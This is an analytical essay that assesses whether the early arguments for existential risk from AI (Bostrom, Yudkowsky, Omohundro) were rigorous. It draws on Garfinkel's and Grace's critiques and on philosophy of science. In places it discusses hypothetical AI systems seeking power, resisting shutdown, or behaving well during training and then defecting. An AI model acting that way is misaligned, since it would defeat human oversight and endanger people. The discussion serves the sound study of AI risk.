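# Defenses of informal argument in early AI risk reasoning

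## The early arguments and the charge that they lacked rigor

Between about 2000 and 2014, a small group of writers argued that machines more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, without anybody intending it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in essays and book chapters. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made part of it in a conference paper. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, presented the fullest version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. None of them had such a machine to study. They relied mostly on informal argument, which meant reasoning in ordinary language with analogies, thought experiments or plausible stories, and without formal definitions, theorems or experiments.

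By 2020 these arguments for working on AI had influenced millions of dollars of philanthropy and many careers, according to Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, had come to doubt that the reasoning was strong enough to justify that much influence. His complaint and others like it make up the rigor critique, the charge that the early AI risk arguments were too vague, incomplete or untested to support their conclusions. The critics who matter most here make this charge but still think the conclusions might be true.

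### The four theses

Bostrom introduced the name "orthogonality thesis" in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and defended the idea again in his book. The thesis holds that an agent, however clever or stupid, could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. He was arguing against the idea that a machine clever enough to outwit people would also be clever enough to see that it ought to treat them well. Humans are a social species and care about loyalty, fairness and reputation. In a passage that *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes, Bostrom wrote that an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

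Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, contains an early version of what Bostrom later named instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Garfinkel illustrates it in Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), a podcast interview, with one system whose only goal is to count the grains of sand in North America accurately and another whose only goal is for the New York Yankees to win the World Series. Neither can succeed if somebody switches it off, so both have a reason to prevent that. The argument does not require either system to be hostile. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) reports that Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both expect advanced systems to pursue self-improvement,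 self-preservation and resources, even when this harms people.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile* argues for value fragility, the claim that a future shaped by values slightly different from human ones could lose nearly everything people care about. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) describes his method as removing one component of human values and imagining the result. Without boredom, for example, the preferred future might be a single perfect moment repeated over and over. If Yudkowsky is right, engineers who get an AI's goals nearly right cannot count on even a roughly good outcome.

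The fourth idea is a fast takeoff, a sudden, large jump in AI capability, often pictured as happening within one system or project. It goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky took this up in his chapter for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and Bostrom worked through it in 2014. In the usual account, a program becomes good at programming and rewrites its own code, which makes it better at rewriting code, and the cycle repeats. Garfinkel, speaking to Hear This Idea, compared the implied pace to economic output multiplying by a thousand in a day, though he allowed that his numbers might be a bit exaggerated. The economist Robin Hanson debated fast takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008. Both expected growth to speed up a great deal, as Garfinkel points out in *AMA or discuss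 my 80K podcast episode*, but they disagreed about how sudden, extreme and localized the increase would be.

### The combined argument and its missing step

Put together, the four theses give an argument of roughly this shape:

1. At some point, perhaps very suddenly, people will build an AI system capable enough to take control of the world if its goals gave it reason to. (Fast takeoff)
2. Such a system could have almost any final goal, so its intelligence does not guarantee good behavior. (Orthogonality)
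3. Most final goals would give such a system reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, at their expense. (Instrumental convergence)
4. A goal that comes close to human values without matching them would still lead to a future of little worth. (Value fragility)
5. The system that people actually build will probably have one of the harmful goals.
6. Therefore the arrival of such a system will probably be a catastrophe.

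The early arguments did not supply line 5. Without it, lines 1 to 4 could all be true and line 6 still false, because engineers might have a method that reliably produces goals from the small harmless region. Lines 2 and 3 concern the goals an AI could have, so reaching line 6, which concerns the goals it will have, requires a premise about how people make these systems.

A counting argument often fills the gap, inferring from "most possible goals would be harmful" that "the goals an AI actually gets will probably be harmful". (Whether the early authors meant to draw this inference is in dispute.) To see where it goes wrong, treat the possible goals as a finite list, and let H be the harmful ones. Line 3 is about H's share of the list, with every goal counted once. Line 6 is about P(H), the sum of p(g) over every goal g in H, where p(g) is the chance that the development process ends with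 goal g. The two numbers must agree if the process is equally likely to pick each goal. Otherwise, H can include nearly every goal on the list while P(H) is close to zero.

Garfinkel's best-known example, recorded by Lempel and colleagues, is about aircraft windows. Most possible ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open. An aircraft with 100 windows, each either open or shut, has 2^100 possible arrangements (about 1.3 × 10^30), and only one has every window shut. Manufacturers do not choose among these arrangements at random, so the count is no reason to predict that airliners will fly with their windows open. He makes the same point about furniture. Most of the preferences a person could have about the arrangement of matter in a room would require tearing every object to pieces, because there are far more ways to arrange fragments than to leave things whole, yet human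 evolution did not produce people with those preferences.

A third and more telling case comes from the Hear This Idea interview. Someone uses rewards and penalties to train a toy train to stop just short of a fork in the track. Most of the journeys the train could "prefer" carry on past the fork, because many destinations lie beyond it. Adding a million more forks, with some branches ending in Antarctica, raises the share of preferences that favor carrying on almost to one, but teaching the train to stop is exactly as easy as before. So the degree of instrumental convergence can rise without making training any harder, at least in a case this simple.

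One of the hosts told Garfinkel that these examples sounded hand-wavy to him. They are informal arguments by analogy. A toy train has no understanding of its trainer, and the trainer can see where it stops, whereas the frightening case is a system that behaves well for as long as people can correct it and badly afterwards. But the examples need only show that the inference they attack is invalid, and one counterexample of the same form is enough for that. The train example does not show that advanced AI will probably be safe. Showing that, or showing that it will probably be dangerous, would take much more than an analogy.

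Scholarly summaries also slide from possibility to probability. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis was about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, presents it as the view that rationality and morality are "entirely independent dimensions". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* goes further, inferring that if the thesis is correct, we should expect no correlation between how intelligent a machine is and how well its goals match ours. That does not follow, because a person of almost any height can have almost any income, yet height and income may still correlate. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* charges that writers defend the modest claim about what is possible and then rely on the more ambitious one, which makes a hostile AI look likelier than anyone has shown it to be.

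Value fragility, combined with the assumption that programmers must write down human values item by item, is the closest the early writing comes to supplying line 5. On that assumption, the target is tiny and the list will have omissions, so programmers will normally miss. This is a real argument, but its strength depends on whether programmers would work this way. Grace thinks the assumption is out of date. Leaving out boredom, she writes, is the sort of mistake a person makes when listing human values from memory, just as a child who draws a face from memory might forget the nose. Machine learning systems, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples, almost never produce a face without a nose. Lempel and colleagues report that Garfinkel has the same doubt. Machines learn to recognize faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can specify precisely either, so he asks why they couldn't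 learn human preferences.

This answers the 2009 version of the worry better than the general worry, because learning an excellent model of what people value does not by itself give a system those values as goals. Grace concedes this when she sets aside the case of a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its trainers want. Such a system's real goals could be almost anything.

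### What Garfinkel accepts and what he denies

In 2018 Garfinkel took his doubts to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, in a conference talk titled *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* Lempel and colleagues recall that it caused a stir. By the time of the 2020 interview, the complaints had become fairly specific. One was that most of the classic arguments relied on toy thought experiments and on fuzzy, abstract concepts such as "optimisation power", "general intelligence" and "goals". Another was that they often assumed massive jumps in a single system's capabilities. There was also very little writing, apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, on how an AI accident could be existential, meaning that it would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Very few skeptical experts had gone through that writing point by point.

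Garfinkel's criticism is easy to overstate. In the question thread that followed the interview, he wrote that he does not think the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses are incorrect as people traditionally formulate them. He thinks "they're not nearly sufficient to establish a high level of risk", although many presentations had treated them as nearly sufficient. He is more critical of the fast takeoff premise. If growth is not sudden, extreme and localized, the classic argument has a false premise as well as a missing one.

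He also had a positive reason for doubting line 5. He thinks the argument from orthogonality is much more worrying if engineers first make a system capable and then separately give it goals. He calls the idea that these two processes are independent the "process orthogonality thesis", and he thinks it is mostly wrong, because the same changes to a system tend to shape both its goals and its abilities. People who train a cleaning robot only to minimize dust will discover their mistake long before the robot could take over the world, and probably before it can turn a doorknob. He grants partial exceptions, since a minus sign in the right place might turn the chess computer Deep Blue into a fairly capable machine for losing at chess. An accident could therefore kill everyone only if training methods that look promising still produce murderous systems and nobody notices until one of those systems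 is capable of it.

Readers in the thread challenged both points. One asked whether a system might seem fine throughout training and reveal otherwise only once it had the power to act. Garfinkel answered that he would expect some failed or harmless deceptions to appear first, and acknowledged that this depended on his expectation of continuous progress. Another reader argued that if goals and capabilities arise together, as the doorknob argument suggests, developers might know which goals they want but be unable to instill them, because the only process that produces a capable system also produces the wrong goals. Garfinkel replied that no sane person has an incentive to deploy something they know to be lethal. That reply addresses known failures but is less helpful when a developer is mistaken about what the process has produced, so the disagreement again depends on how gradually the failures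 would appear.

In 2020 he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI within the next century at "something in the .1%-1% range". He said this was at the low end of views among people working on the problem, but more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern. He supported continuing to expand the field of AI safety. Lempel and colleagues quote him as saying that he would not endorse telling people to drop other good work for AI before someone had analyzed the arguments much better.

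By May 2023, when he was acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, his estimate had risen. He told Hear This Idea that he moved between "low single digits" and "mid single digits" for the century, still below the average for the field. He added that nobody's figure deserves much confidence, since there is no agreed starting probability or way to weigh the evidence. His criticisms had barely changed. He still accepted orthogonality with minor quibbles and found a large gap between convergence and any forecast, though he said that the gap might be closable and that people had made progress in closing it.

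He had also sharpened his objection to fast takeoff. In the classic story, a program edits its own code and is better a moment later. But a machine learning system gets its abilities from a long training run that uses a great deal of computing power and data, and the training code matters less. This seems right as a criticism of the mechanism in the early texts, but it leaves open whether AI systems could speed up AI research in some other way, such as by finding better training methods.

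The interview also shows how someone can think an argument is weak and still take its conclusion seriously. Garfinkel expected that more scrutiny would probably make people less worried. He gave perhaps a 10 percent chance that the arguments are very strong, like a valid proof with some gaps. If strong arguments implied a 50 percent chance of catastrophe (an illustrative figure, not his), that possibility alone would add five percentage points to the total risk. He also thought safety failures were the most important long-term AI risk to work on, because he could at least see how the work might change the outcome. He held this view even though he considered some other harms more likely, including damage to democracy once human labor loses its value.

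For evidence about line 5, he looked to human evolution because it is an actual selection process. Violence toward others often carried a penalty in human prehistory, and most people now have an aversion to it that extends even to drone strikes and killing chimpanzees. Training that penalizes violence more consistently might instill a stronger aversion in machines. But some people are psychopaths, and some care about the welfare of digital minds in distant galaxies, a concern nobody would have predicted from the selection pressures. He found this evidence more reassuring than the most worried people do, but less so than the calm ones do. The evidence is thin but relevant, because it concerns what reward and penalty tend to produce, which we can't learn by counting possible goals.

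### One word in two senses

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI shifts between two meanings of "intelligence". They reduce the argument to two premises: the singularity claim, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The singularity claim requires general intelligence, the broad capacity that humans have and that would let a machine escape their control. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to given goals. A machine with general intelligence could presumably also ask whether a goal such as counting sand is worth pursuing, so it is not obvious that such a machine could have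 any goal whatever. The argument is invalid if "intelligence" has different meanings in the two premises, and if it has the same meaning in both, Müller and Cannon doubt that both premises are true.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a reply that appeared within months, argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. The reply seems largely successful. A machine would escape human control through skill at getting results, which includes predicting people and planning around them, and it is hard to see why that skill should require a readiness to revise its own final goals. A system might even be able to reason about whether its goal is worthwhile without its conclusion affecting its behavior. Still, anyone who uses the argument now has to say which sense of intelligence they mean and defend the singularity claim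 in that sense, which the early texts did not clearly do.

The conclusion in this reconstruction is weaker than line 6. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum post about the paper, the premises imply that a superintelligence is possible and might have a goal at odds with human existence. Premises about possibility can support a claim about what "might" happen, and the argument may well succeed once the ambiguity is resolved. Garfinkel objects to the step from "might" to "probably". A reader can therefore consistently reject Müller and Cannon's criticism and accept Garfinkel's. Much of the disagreement over whether the early case "works" comes from people having different conclusions in mind.

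### Grace's list of gaps

In August 2022 Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, published a list of gaps in what she called the basic case. Her version has three steps. Superhuman AI systems will tend to be goal-directed; their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe; and systems with bad goals would be able to take the future out of human hands, quickly or slowly. In the second step she states line 5 explicitly and gives reasons for it, including that nobody knows a procedure for giving an AI any specific goal. So by 2022 the missing premise had been stated, and the dispute had moved to how well those reasons support it. Grace did not claim that the gaps were fatal, and she thought somebody could probably fill some of them.

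She begins with the range of systems that "goal-directed" could describe. A utility maximizer is at one extreme. It always does whatever scores highest on a fixed measure of how good outcomes are, and for many such measures it would have a reason to control everything it could. A thermostat is at the other extreme. She imagines a machine in between, built from a huge number of fixed reflexes (if in the hallway, move north), that tidies a house dependably and never searches for strange new ways to tidy it. Economic pressure may well favor systems with goals in some sense, but it may not favor the sense that makes instrumental convergence dangerous, since a system that disregards everything outside its objective is also a bad product.

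She treats bad goals as a matter of degree. The early arguments support the claim that the distance d between the values that training gives an AI and the values of the people who trained it will not be zero. But people's values also differ, and people don't usually consider a future run on another human's values to be doom, so some distance t greater than zero is tolerable. Catastrophe requires d > t, and the basic case estimates neither. An AI's goals can also be short-term. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to spend it accumulating resources.

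Grace disputes the common argument that humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence and that something smarter would therefore dominate humans. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from shared knowledge and coordination. The Manhattan Project occupied about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace admits that this point could also support the case for AI power, since AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. Her objection about takeoff is that feedback loops run at very different speeds. Technology has long helped to improve technology, so the existence of a feedback loop does not establish that there will be an intelligence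 explosion.

In her last objection, Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals, their goals do not match human values, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual can. The argument then implies that corporations will probably destroy the future, which few people believe. Defenders can answer that corporations consist of humans, or are not clever or coherent enough. Grace argues that those differences then belong in the argument as premises, where readers can examine them.

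Her conclusion was close to Garfinkel's. She thought enough of the uncertainties might resolve in the dangerous direction to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she did not see how someone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Five things that "rigor" can mean

These critics, and the people who repeat their complaints, mean different things by "rigor." They make at least five separate demands, and the early arguments met some of them better than others.

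One demand is for explicit premises and valid steps. Bostrom's 2012 paper meets it fairly well for the individual theses, stating lines 2 and 3 as labeled claims with definitions and qualifications. The failure is at line 5. The youth of the field excuses this failure less than any other, because writing down a premise and marking it as unsupported requires no mathematics or experiments.

The demand for precise concepts is a different matter. "Intelligence" in lines 1 and 2, "goal" in lines 2 to 5 and "control" in line 1 are all loose, and Müller and Cannon, like Grace, show that this looseness can hide a gap in the argument. Yet Garfinkel himself doubts that a formal definition of "goal" is coming. He considers the concept useful but intrinsically fuzzy, and sees no definite answer to what his cat's utility function is. Under a fair version of the demand, some concepts can stay loose, but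 a premise true only of perfect utility maximizers should not support a conclusion about every system with something like a goal.

Formalization means restating a claim in mathematical definitions so that someone can prove or refute it. Omohundro borrowed from the economic theory of rational choice, but the early statements of the four theses were not theorems. Other researchers later proved results about power-seeking that correspond to line 3. Even a perfect theorem there would not affect line 5, because the proportion of goals that favor some behavior, however exactly computed, is not a fact about training, as the toy train shows. Formalization is probably the one of the five demands whose absence damaged the argument least.

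Line 5 is an empirical claim, but there was no experimental evidence for it because there were no systems of the relevant kind to test. Garfinkel told Hear This Idea that in most fields it is hard to do good work in the abstract, with few details and little feedback, and that this had held back thinking about advanced AI for most of the field's short history. As late as 2016, the impressive systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, were scientifically interesting but had no real-world implications.

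The remaining demand is for scrutiny by hostile readers, and the record on this is mixed. Garfinkel acknowledged that Hanson and Grace had published good critiques more than a decade before the 2020 interview, but he thought that far more effort should have gone into criticizing the arguments, and into restating them for machine learning, in the years just after *Superintelligence*. He also thought that an influential 2018 post by the researcher Paul Christiano against fast takeoff could have appeared in the mid-2000s. One respondent, however, recalled that the main rival views were already visible by 2016, and that by the summer of 2017 people at key organizations were saying that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture. Another pointed to objections he had posted himself. These accounts are consistent if the criticism existed mainly in conversation and scattered posts,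 where a newcomer deciding on a career was unlikely to find it.

Defenders of the early writers have answered in four ways. The first is that young fields have to reason informally because they still lack the shared concepts and methods that rigorous work requires. The second is that the early arguments were meant to shift the burden of proof, by showing that nobody was entitled to assume a superintelligent machine would be safe. The third is that caution about dangerous systems needs no proof, since a plausible way for such a system to fail is reason enough to take precautions. The fourth is that it is a mistake to demand formal rigor about systems nobody has built, because definitions and theorems do not yet have anything definite to describe.

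## Informal reasoning in fields without settled methods

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers want, often call their field "pre-paradigmatic". The word comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, and suggests a defense of the early arguments. Sciences start with people arguing about what the subject is, before there are theorems or standard experiments, so it seems unfair to blame Yudkowsky or Bostrom for doing the same.

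### What Kuhn meant

In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) uses "paradigm" for a past achievement that a scientific community treats as the foundation for its further work. The achievement has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was a paradigm for the study of light in the eighteenth century. A pre-paradigmatic field has no such achievement, so its members do not share concepts, methods or standards for judging work.

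One of Kuhn's examples is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. Some thought attraction and friction were fundamental and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others considered attraction and repulsion equally fundamental but struggled to explain conduction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which helped explain conduction but made many attractions and repulsions harder to explain. Several people in this group had the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar persuaded most of the others, though his theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians could then stop arguing about fundamentals and do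 more precise work.

Kuhn insisted that people working before such a breakthrough were scientists, but he also wrote of optics before Newton that "the net result of their activity was something less than science". Both defenders and critics of the early AI writers can therefore quote him.

The comparison with AI risk is weaker than it looks, however, because the electricians could rub a glass rod and see what happened, even though they had no shared theory. Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom agreed on a good deal of theory but had no superintelligent machine to observe. Kuhn's history helps to explain why people who run experiments can still disagree about fundamentals, but it is much less useful for understanding a field where nobody can run the relevant experiments.

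### Working on an idea and believing it

In steps, the defense goes like this:

1. A field without shared concepts and methods has to begin with informal argument.
2. From about 2000 to 2014, the study of catastrophic risk from AI was a field of that kind.
3. So its writers were entitled to argue informally.
4. So their conclusions deserve belief.

Line 1 is a historical claim, and Kuhn's cases mostly support it, at least if "informal" means "without agreed methods". Line 3 is about what people may do, and it seems reasonable if a science can't get started any other way. Line 4 is a much stronger claim, and it doesn't follow from the lines above it. People rarely write line 4 down, but they rely on it when they answer "this argument has a gap" with "the field was young" and then go on asserting the conclusion.

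In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan drew the distinction that is missing here, between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, an introduction to the debate that followed, explains that accepting a theory in Laudan's sense means treating it "as if it were true", while pursuing it means working on it. Nyrup, in a doctoral thesis on the distinction, says that pursuit includes spending time and resources on testing a hypothesis, developing it or applying it to new areas. People can do any of this without believing the hypothesis.

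Without some such distinction, it is hard to see how science could change. A new theory nearly always has less support than the old one, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory would get the chance to catch up. When John Dalton proposed that matter consists of atoms, the leading theory in chemistry held that elements bond more readily with some elements than with others, and it had a century of support. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it predicted that substances combine in definite ratios, which chemists could measure. Fischer's more recent example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which was worth testing when much of the research still favored stomach acid as the cause.

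A good reason to pursue an idea can even be a reason to doubt it. Nyrup takes an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. Every circle is an ellipse, so the theory that all planets move in circles cannot be more probable than the theory that they all move in ellipses. But more possible observations would refute the circle theory than the ellipse theory, so Popper thought scientists should test the circle theory first.

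The standard for informal arguments is fairly lenient when they are used to decide what to investigate. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) points out that scientists deciding what to work on regularly use analogies and rules of thumb that would look suspect as grounds for accepting a claim. The thought experiments in the early AI risk literature fit that description well, and they were decent reasons to investigate the risk.

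Pursuing a theory has its own standards, though. Laudan's rule was that it is always rational to pursue the research tradition with the highest rate of progress, meaning the number of new problems it solves per unit of time. Fischer objects that a brand new theory has no record of solved problems, so the rule cannot justify being the first to work on it. The rule also assumes that recent progress will continue, but someone deciding whether to join a tradition wants to know whether it will. Earlier, von Eckardt (1990) criticized the rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* with cognitive science in mind, at a time when people disputed whether that field was worth pursuing. In 2008, the study of AI risk had solved hardly any problems, so Laudan's rule gives little support for pursuing it then.

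Fischer also describes a more usable test, which the philosopher Laurie Anne Whitt proposed in 1992. An analogy is a good guide to research if scientists understand the familiar side well, the theory of that side is well established, the two sides correspond in an exact way, and some of the correspondence still needs exploring. Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system does well on all four counts. The analogy that superintelligent machines would be to humans as humans are to other animals does worse. It leaves plenty to explore, but people disagree about why humans dominate other animals, as Grace's objections about shared knowledge and coordination show, and nobody has said exactly which human feature corresponds to which feature of a machine.

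Duerr and Fischer propose weighing the knowledge a project is expected to yield against the effort it will take. A handful of people writing essays in 2008 used few resources, so even a small chance of learning something important could justify the work. By 2020 the same arguments were influencing funding and career choices, so they needed to be correspondingly stronger. Garfinkel supports the field but is reluctant to recruit people into it, which fits this reasoning closely.

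### How alignment researchers have put the defense

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the defense a name in a November 2018 research update. He wrote that MIRI was aiming at "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. One of his examples was infinity, since even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you add to it or subtract it from both sides of an equation. Mathematics students today avoid this confusion because later mathematicians developed better concepts.

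This sensibly explains why someone might spend years on loose, conceptual work, but it also makes confident forecasts harder to defend. If researchers are still confused about what a goal is, they are probably also confused when they claim that most goals would lead a machine to resist being switched off. The explanation of how deconfusion would lead to safer machines was also vague enough that later researchers had to set out several versions of it before they could assess it.

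MIRI's version has a further difficulty. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) mentions that the same update explained a decision to keep new results private by default. MIRI may have had good reasons for that. But private results cannot settle disputes among people who have never seen them, whereas Franklin could end the quarrels among electricians because the others could examine his explanation and the jar for themselves.

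Yudkowsky made a similar case in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", an October 2018 dialogue set in a world where people expect to build powerful rockets but have never discovered Newton's physics. One character wants to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. The other objects that nobody plans to reach the moon by cannon, and that the real Earth has an atmosphere. The first replies, in effect, that people who cannot solve the simplified problem have no idea how to aim a real rocket either.

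The dialogue is a good answer to someone who thinks idealized questions are always a waste of time. It is very weak evidence that MIRI had chosen the right idealized questions, because the reader already knows that Newton's physics works. An alchemist could have written an equally appealing dialogue about the need to understand the basic principles of turning lead into gold.

In 2021, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi compared alignment research to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, when no one can gather data on it or test drugs. Alignment researchers are in the same position, he argued, because they are trying to solve a problem posed by a technology that does not exist yet. Scientists normally check claims against the world, and engineers normally build something, watch it fail and fix it, but alignment researchers cannot use either method unchanged. He concluded that they should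 use every way of producing knowledge they can find and be explicit about which one they are using.

Shimi's favorite source was theoretical computer science, where researchers often have to draw conclusions from what they cannot do. He compared instrumental convergence to a technique called smoothed analysis. Some algorithms are extremely slow on a few awkward inputs but fast in practice. If T(x) is the running time on input x, worst-case analysis takes the largest value of T(x). Smoothed analysis adds a little random noise e to each input, averages T(x + e) over the noise, and takes the largest of these averages. If the awkward inputs are rare and isolated, the noise moves the input away from them and the average stays small. Shimi suggested that goals without dangerous subgoals are like those isolated inputs, so a developer who aimed for a harmless goal and missed slightly would probably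 end up with a harmful one. Later mathematical work by Alex Turner and colleagues found that, in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of shuffling the rewards among outcomes favor seeking power.

Shimi's analogy to smoothed analysis is clever, and it improves on simply counting goals because he at least tries to describe how developers might miss the goal they intend. Smoothed analysis is informative about real algorithms because small random errors are a plausible model of how real inputs vary, but shuffling which reward belongs to which outcome is not obviously a plausible model of how training goes wrong. Garfinkel's toy train example also shows that the count can change enormously while the training stays the same. Shimi noted that neither Bostrom nor Turner claimed to know how people will pick goals from the space of possible ones. His analogy suggests that it would be useful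 to find out what errors in training actually look like, but until someone does, it gives little reason to believe line 5 of the original argument.

Shimi's account of the orthogonality thesis is more successful. After decades of work, computer scientists still don't know whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, but they have proved that certain methods of proof can't answer the question on their own. Shimi thinks the orthogonality thesis is useful in a similar way, because it shows that an argument that a machine will behave well simply because it is intelligent needs something more. For this purpose, it matters less that the thesis predicts nothing and may not be literally true in every odd case.

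The most direct use of the young-field defense came in the question thread after Garfinkel's 2020 interview. Sammy Martin, a reader, argued that the classic theses were correct but abstract, and that people had applied them too literally. He wrote that any argument for AI risk needs orthogonality, convergence and eventual fast progress, plus further premises about how people will develop AI. In his view, the early writers had mistaken a vague first picture for the whole argument. Martin compared this to the early development of a new scientific field, and thought the comparison should make people less suspicious of complicated conceptual arguments about AI.

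Garfinkel agreed with part of this. He thought the old and new arguments shared a core intuition that if AI systems are more powerful than people and have different goals, people will not be able to stop them from doing harm, and that small but important differences in goals might be hard to rule out. He thought there was something to this intuition and expected to keep thinking so even if the newer arguments also turned out to have major problems. But he was not sure that anyone could turn it into a detailed argument that works. He also objected to the fast takeoff premise. If that premise is false, later writers have had to replace part of the picture rather than fill it in.

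That last point seems right, and it limits what Martin's comparison can show. People can check, premise by premise, whether a field has filled in a sketch or replaced it with a different one without acknowledging it. An unchanged conclusion doesn't settle the question. If anything, a conclusion that survives the replacement of its premises should make readers ask what supported it originally.

### Darwin and Poe

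Charles Darwin's work is the strongest example in defense of informal argument. He published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, in ordinary prose, and admitted in it that nobody knew the laws of inheritance, which was a serious gap. Most people assumed that offspring were a blend of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that blending would dilute a useful new trait before natural selection could do much with it. If each child is the exact average of two randomly paired parents, and the variance of a trait among the parents is V, the variance among the children is (V + V)/4, or V/2. After ten generations less than a thousandth of the original variance is left. Darwin's own theory of heredity, published in 1868, was wrong. Gregor Mendel's work on peas, which biologists largely ignored until 1900, solved the problem. Parents pass on discrete units that do not blend, so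 the variation survives.

Darwin's argument for evolution was informal and lacked an account of heredity, yet it turned out to be right. But he also had extensive evidence from fossils, the distribution of species across islands and continents, and animal breeding. He did not know how offspring come to resemble their parents, but breeding showed that they do. Biologists pursued the whole theory but accepted it in pieces as the evidence came in. Within a couple of decades most naturalists believed in common descent, for which the evidence was strongest. Natural selection, which depended on the missing account of heredity, remained in dispute into the twentieth century.

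A missing mechanism therefore doesn't defeat an argument if people can observe the effect the mechanism is supposed to produce. In 2014 nobody could observe the equivalent effect for line 5, which would have been trained machines reliably ending up with dangerous goals.

A more awkward example is Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay on a famous chess-playing automaton that the showman Johann Maelzel was exhibiting in the United States. Poe argued that a person had to be hidden inside, and he was right. One of his main arguments, which he thought made the matter certain, was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that a machine can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the last, because the opponent is free to choose.

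Poe's argument that anything that plays chess cannot be a pure machine is valid, but its premise, that pure machines cannot play chess, is false. A machine needs only a fixed rule that gives a reply for every position that might come up, so it does not have to know in advance what the opponent will do. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could find such replies by searching through possible continuations. Poe was certain of his premise, but he lacked the concept of such a rule.

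Poe also had much better evidence than his theory about machines. He noticed that one of Maelzel's assistants was never visible during a performance, and that the exhibition had stopped when this man was ill. A reader who knew only that Poe's conclusion was correct might have credited his theory rather than his observations. The same could happen with AI, because neither a disaster nor a safe outcome would show whether the early arguments were good.

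Poe's essay also shows that explicit premises are not enough. His reasoning was clearer than most early writing on AI risk, but it was still wrong about something fundamental. The young-field defense is right that people without the right concepts make confident mistakes, but the writers it defends are at least as vulnerable to such mistakes as their critics.

### Failed fields, and confidence in either direction

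Kuhn's examples are all fields that eventually grew up. Plenty of others did not. In the early nineteenth century phrenologists had societies, journals and large collections of cases, and claimed to read a person's character from the shape of the skull. They too could have asked for patience. If every successful science went through an informal stage and every failed one did as well, then learning that a field is in that stage leaves the odds of success exactly where they were:

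P(success | informal stage) / P(failure | informal stage) = P(success) / P(failure)

Defenders can reply that if failures and successes both begin informally, then informality is no evidence of failure. This is correct, and a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the early arguments just for being in prose, but it does not answer Garfinkel, who named the specific premises he found missing or doubtful.

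One commenter on alignment research draws a harsher conclusion from the label "pre-paradigmatic". He expects more than 80 percent of the field's intellectual output to be thrown away eventually, because that is what the label means, and he thinks outsiders should give such a field little credibility. The figure is a guess, but the logic is hard to avoid. People who excuse a field's mistakes because it is immature cannot also expect others to trust it like a mature one.

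The field's immaturity should also count against confidence that AI will be safe. shminux (2023), in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, asks how anybody can be very confident of either doom or safety without empirical confirmation or sound theory. Analogies with past inventions that turned out well are also informal arguments.

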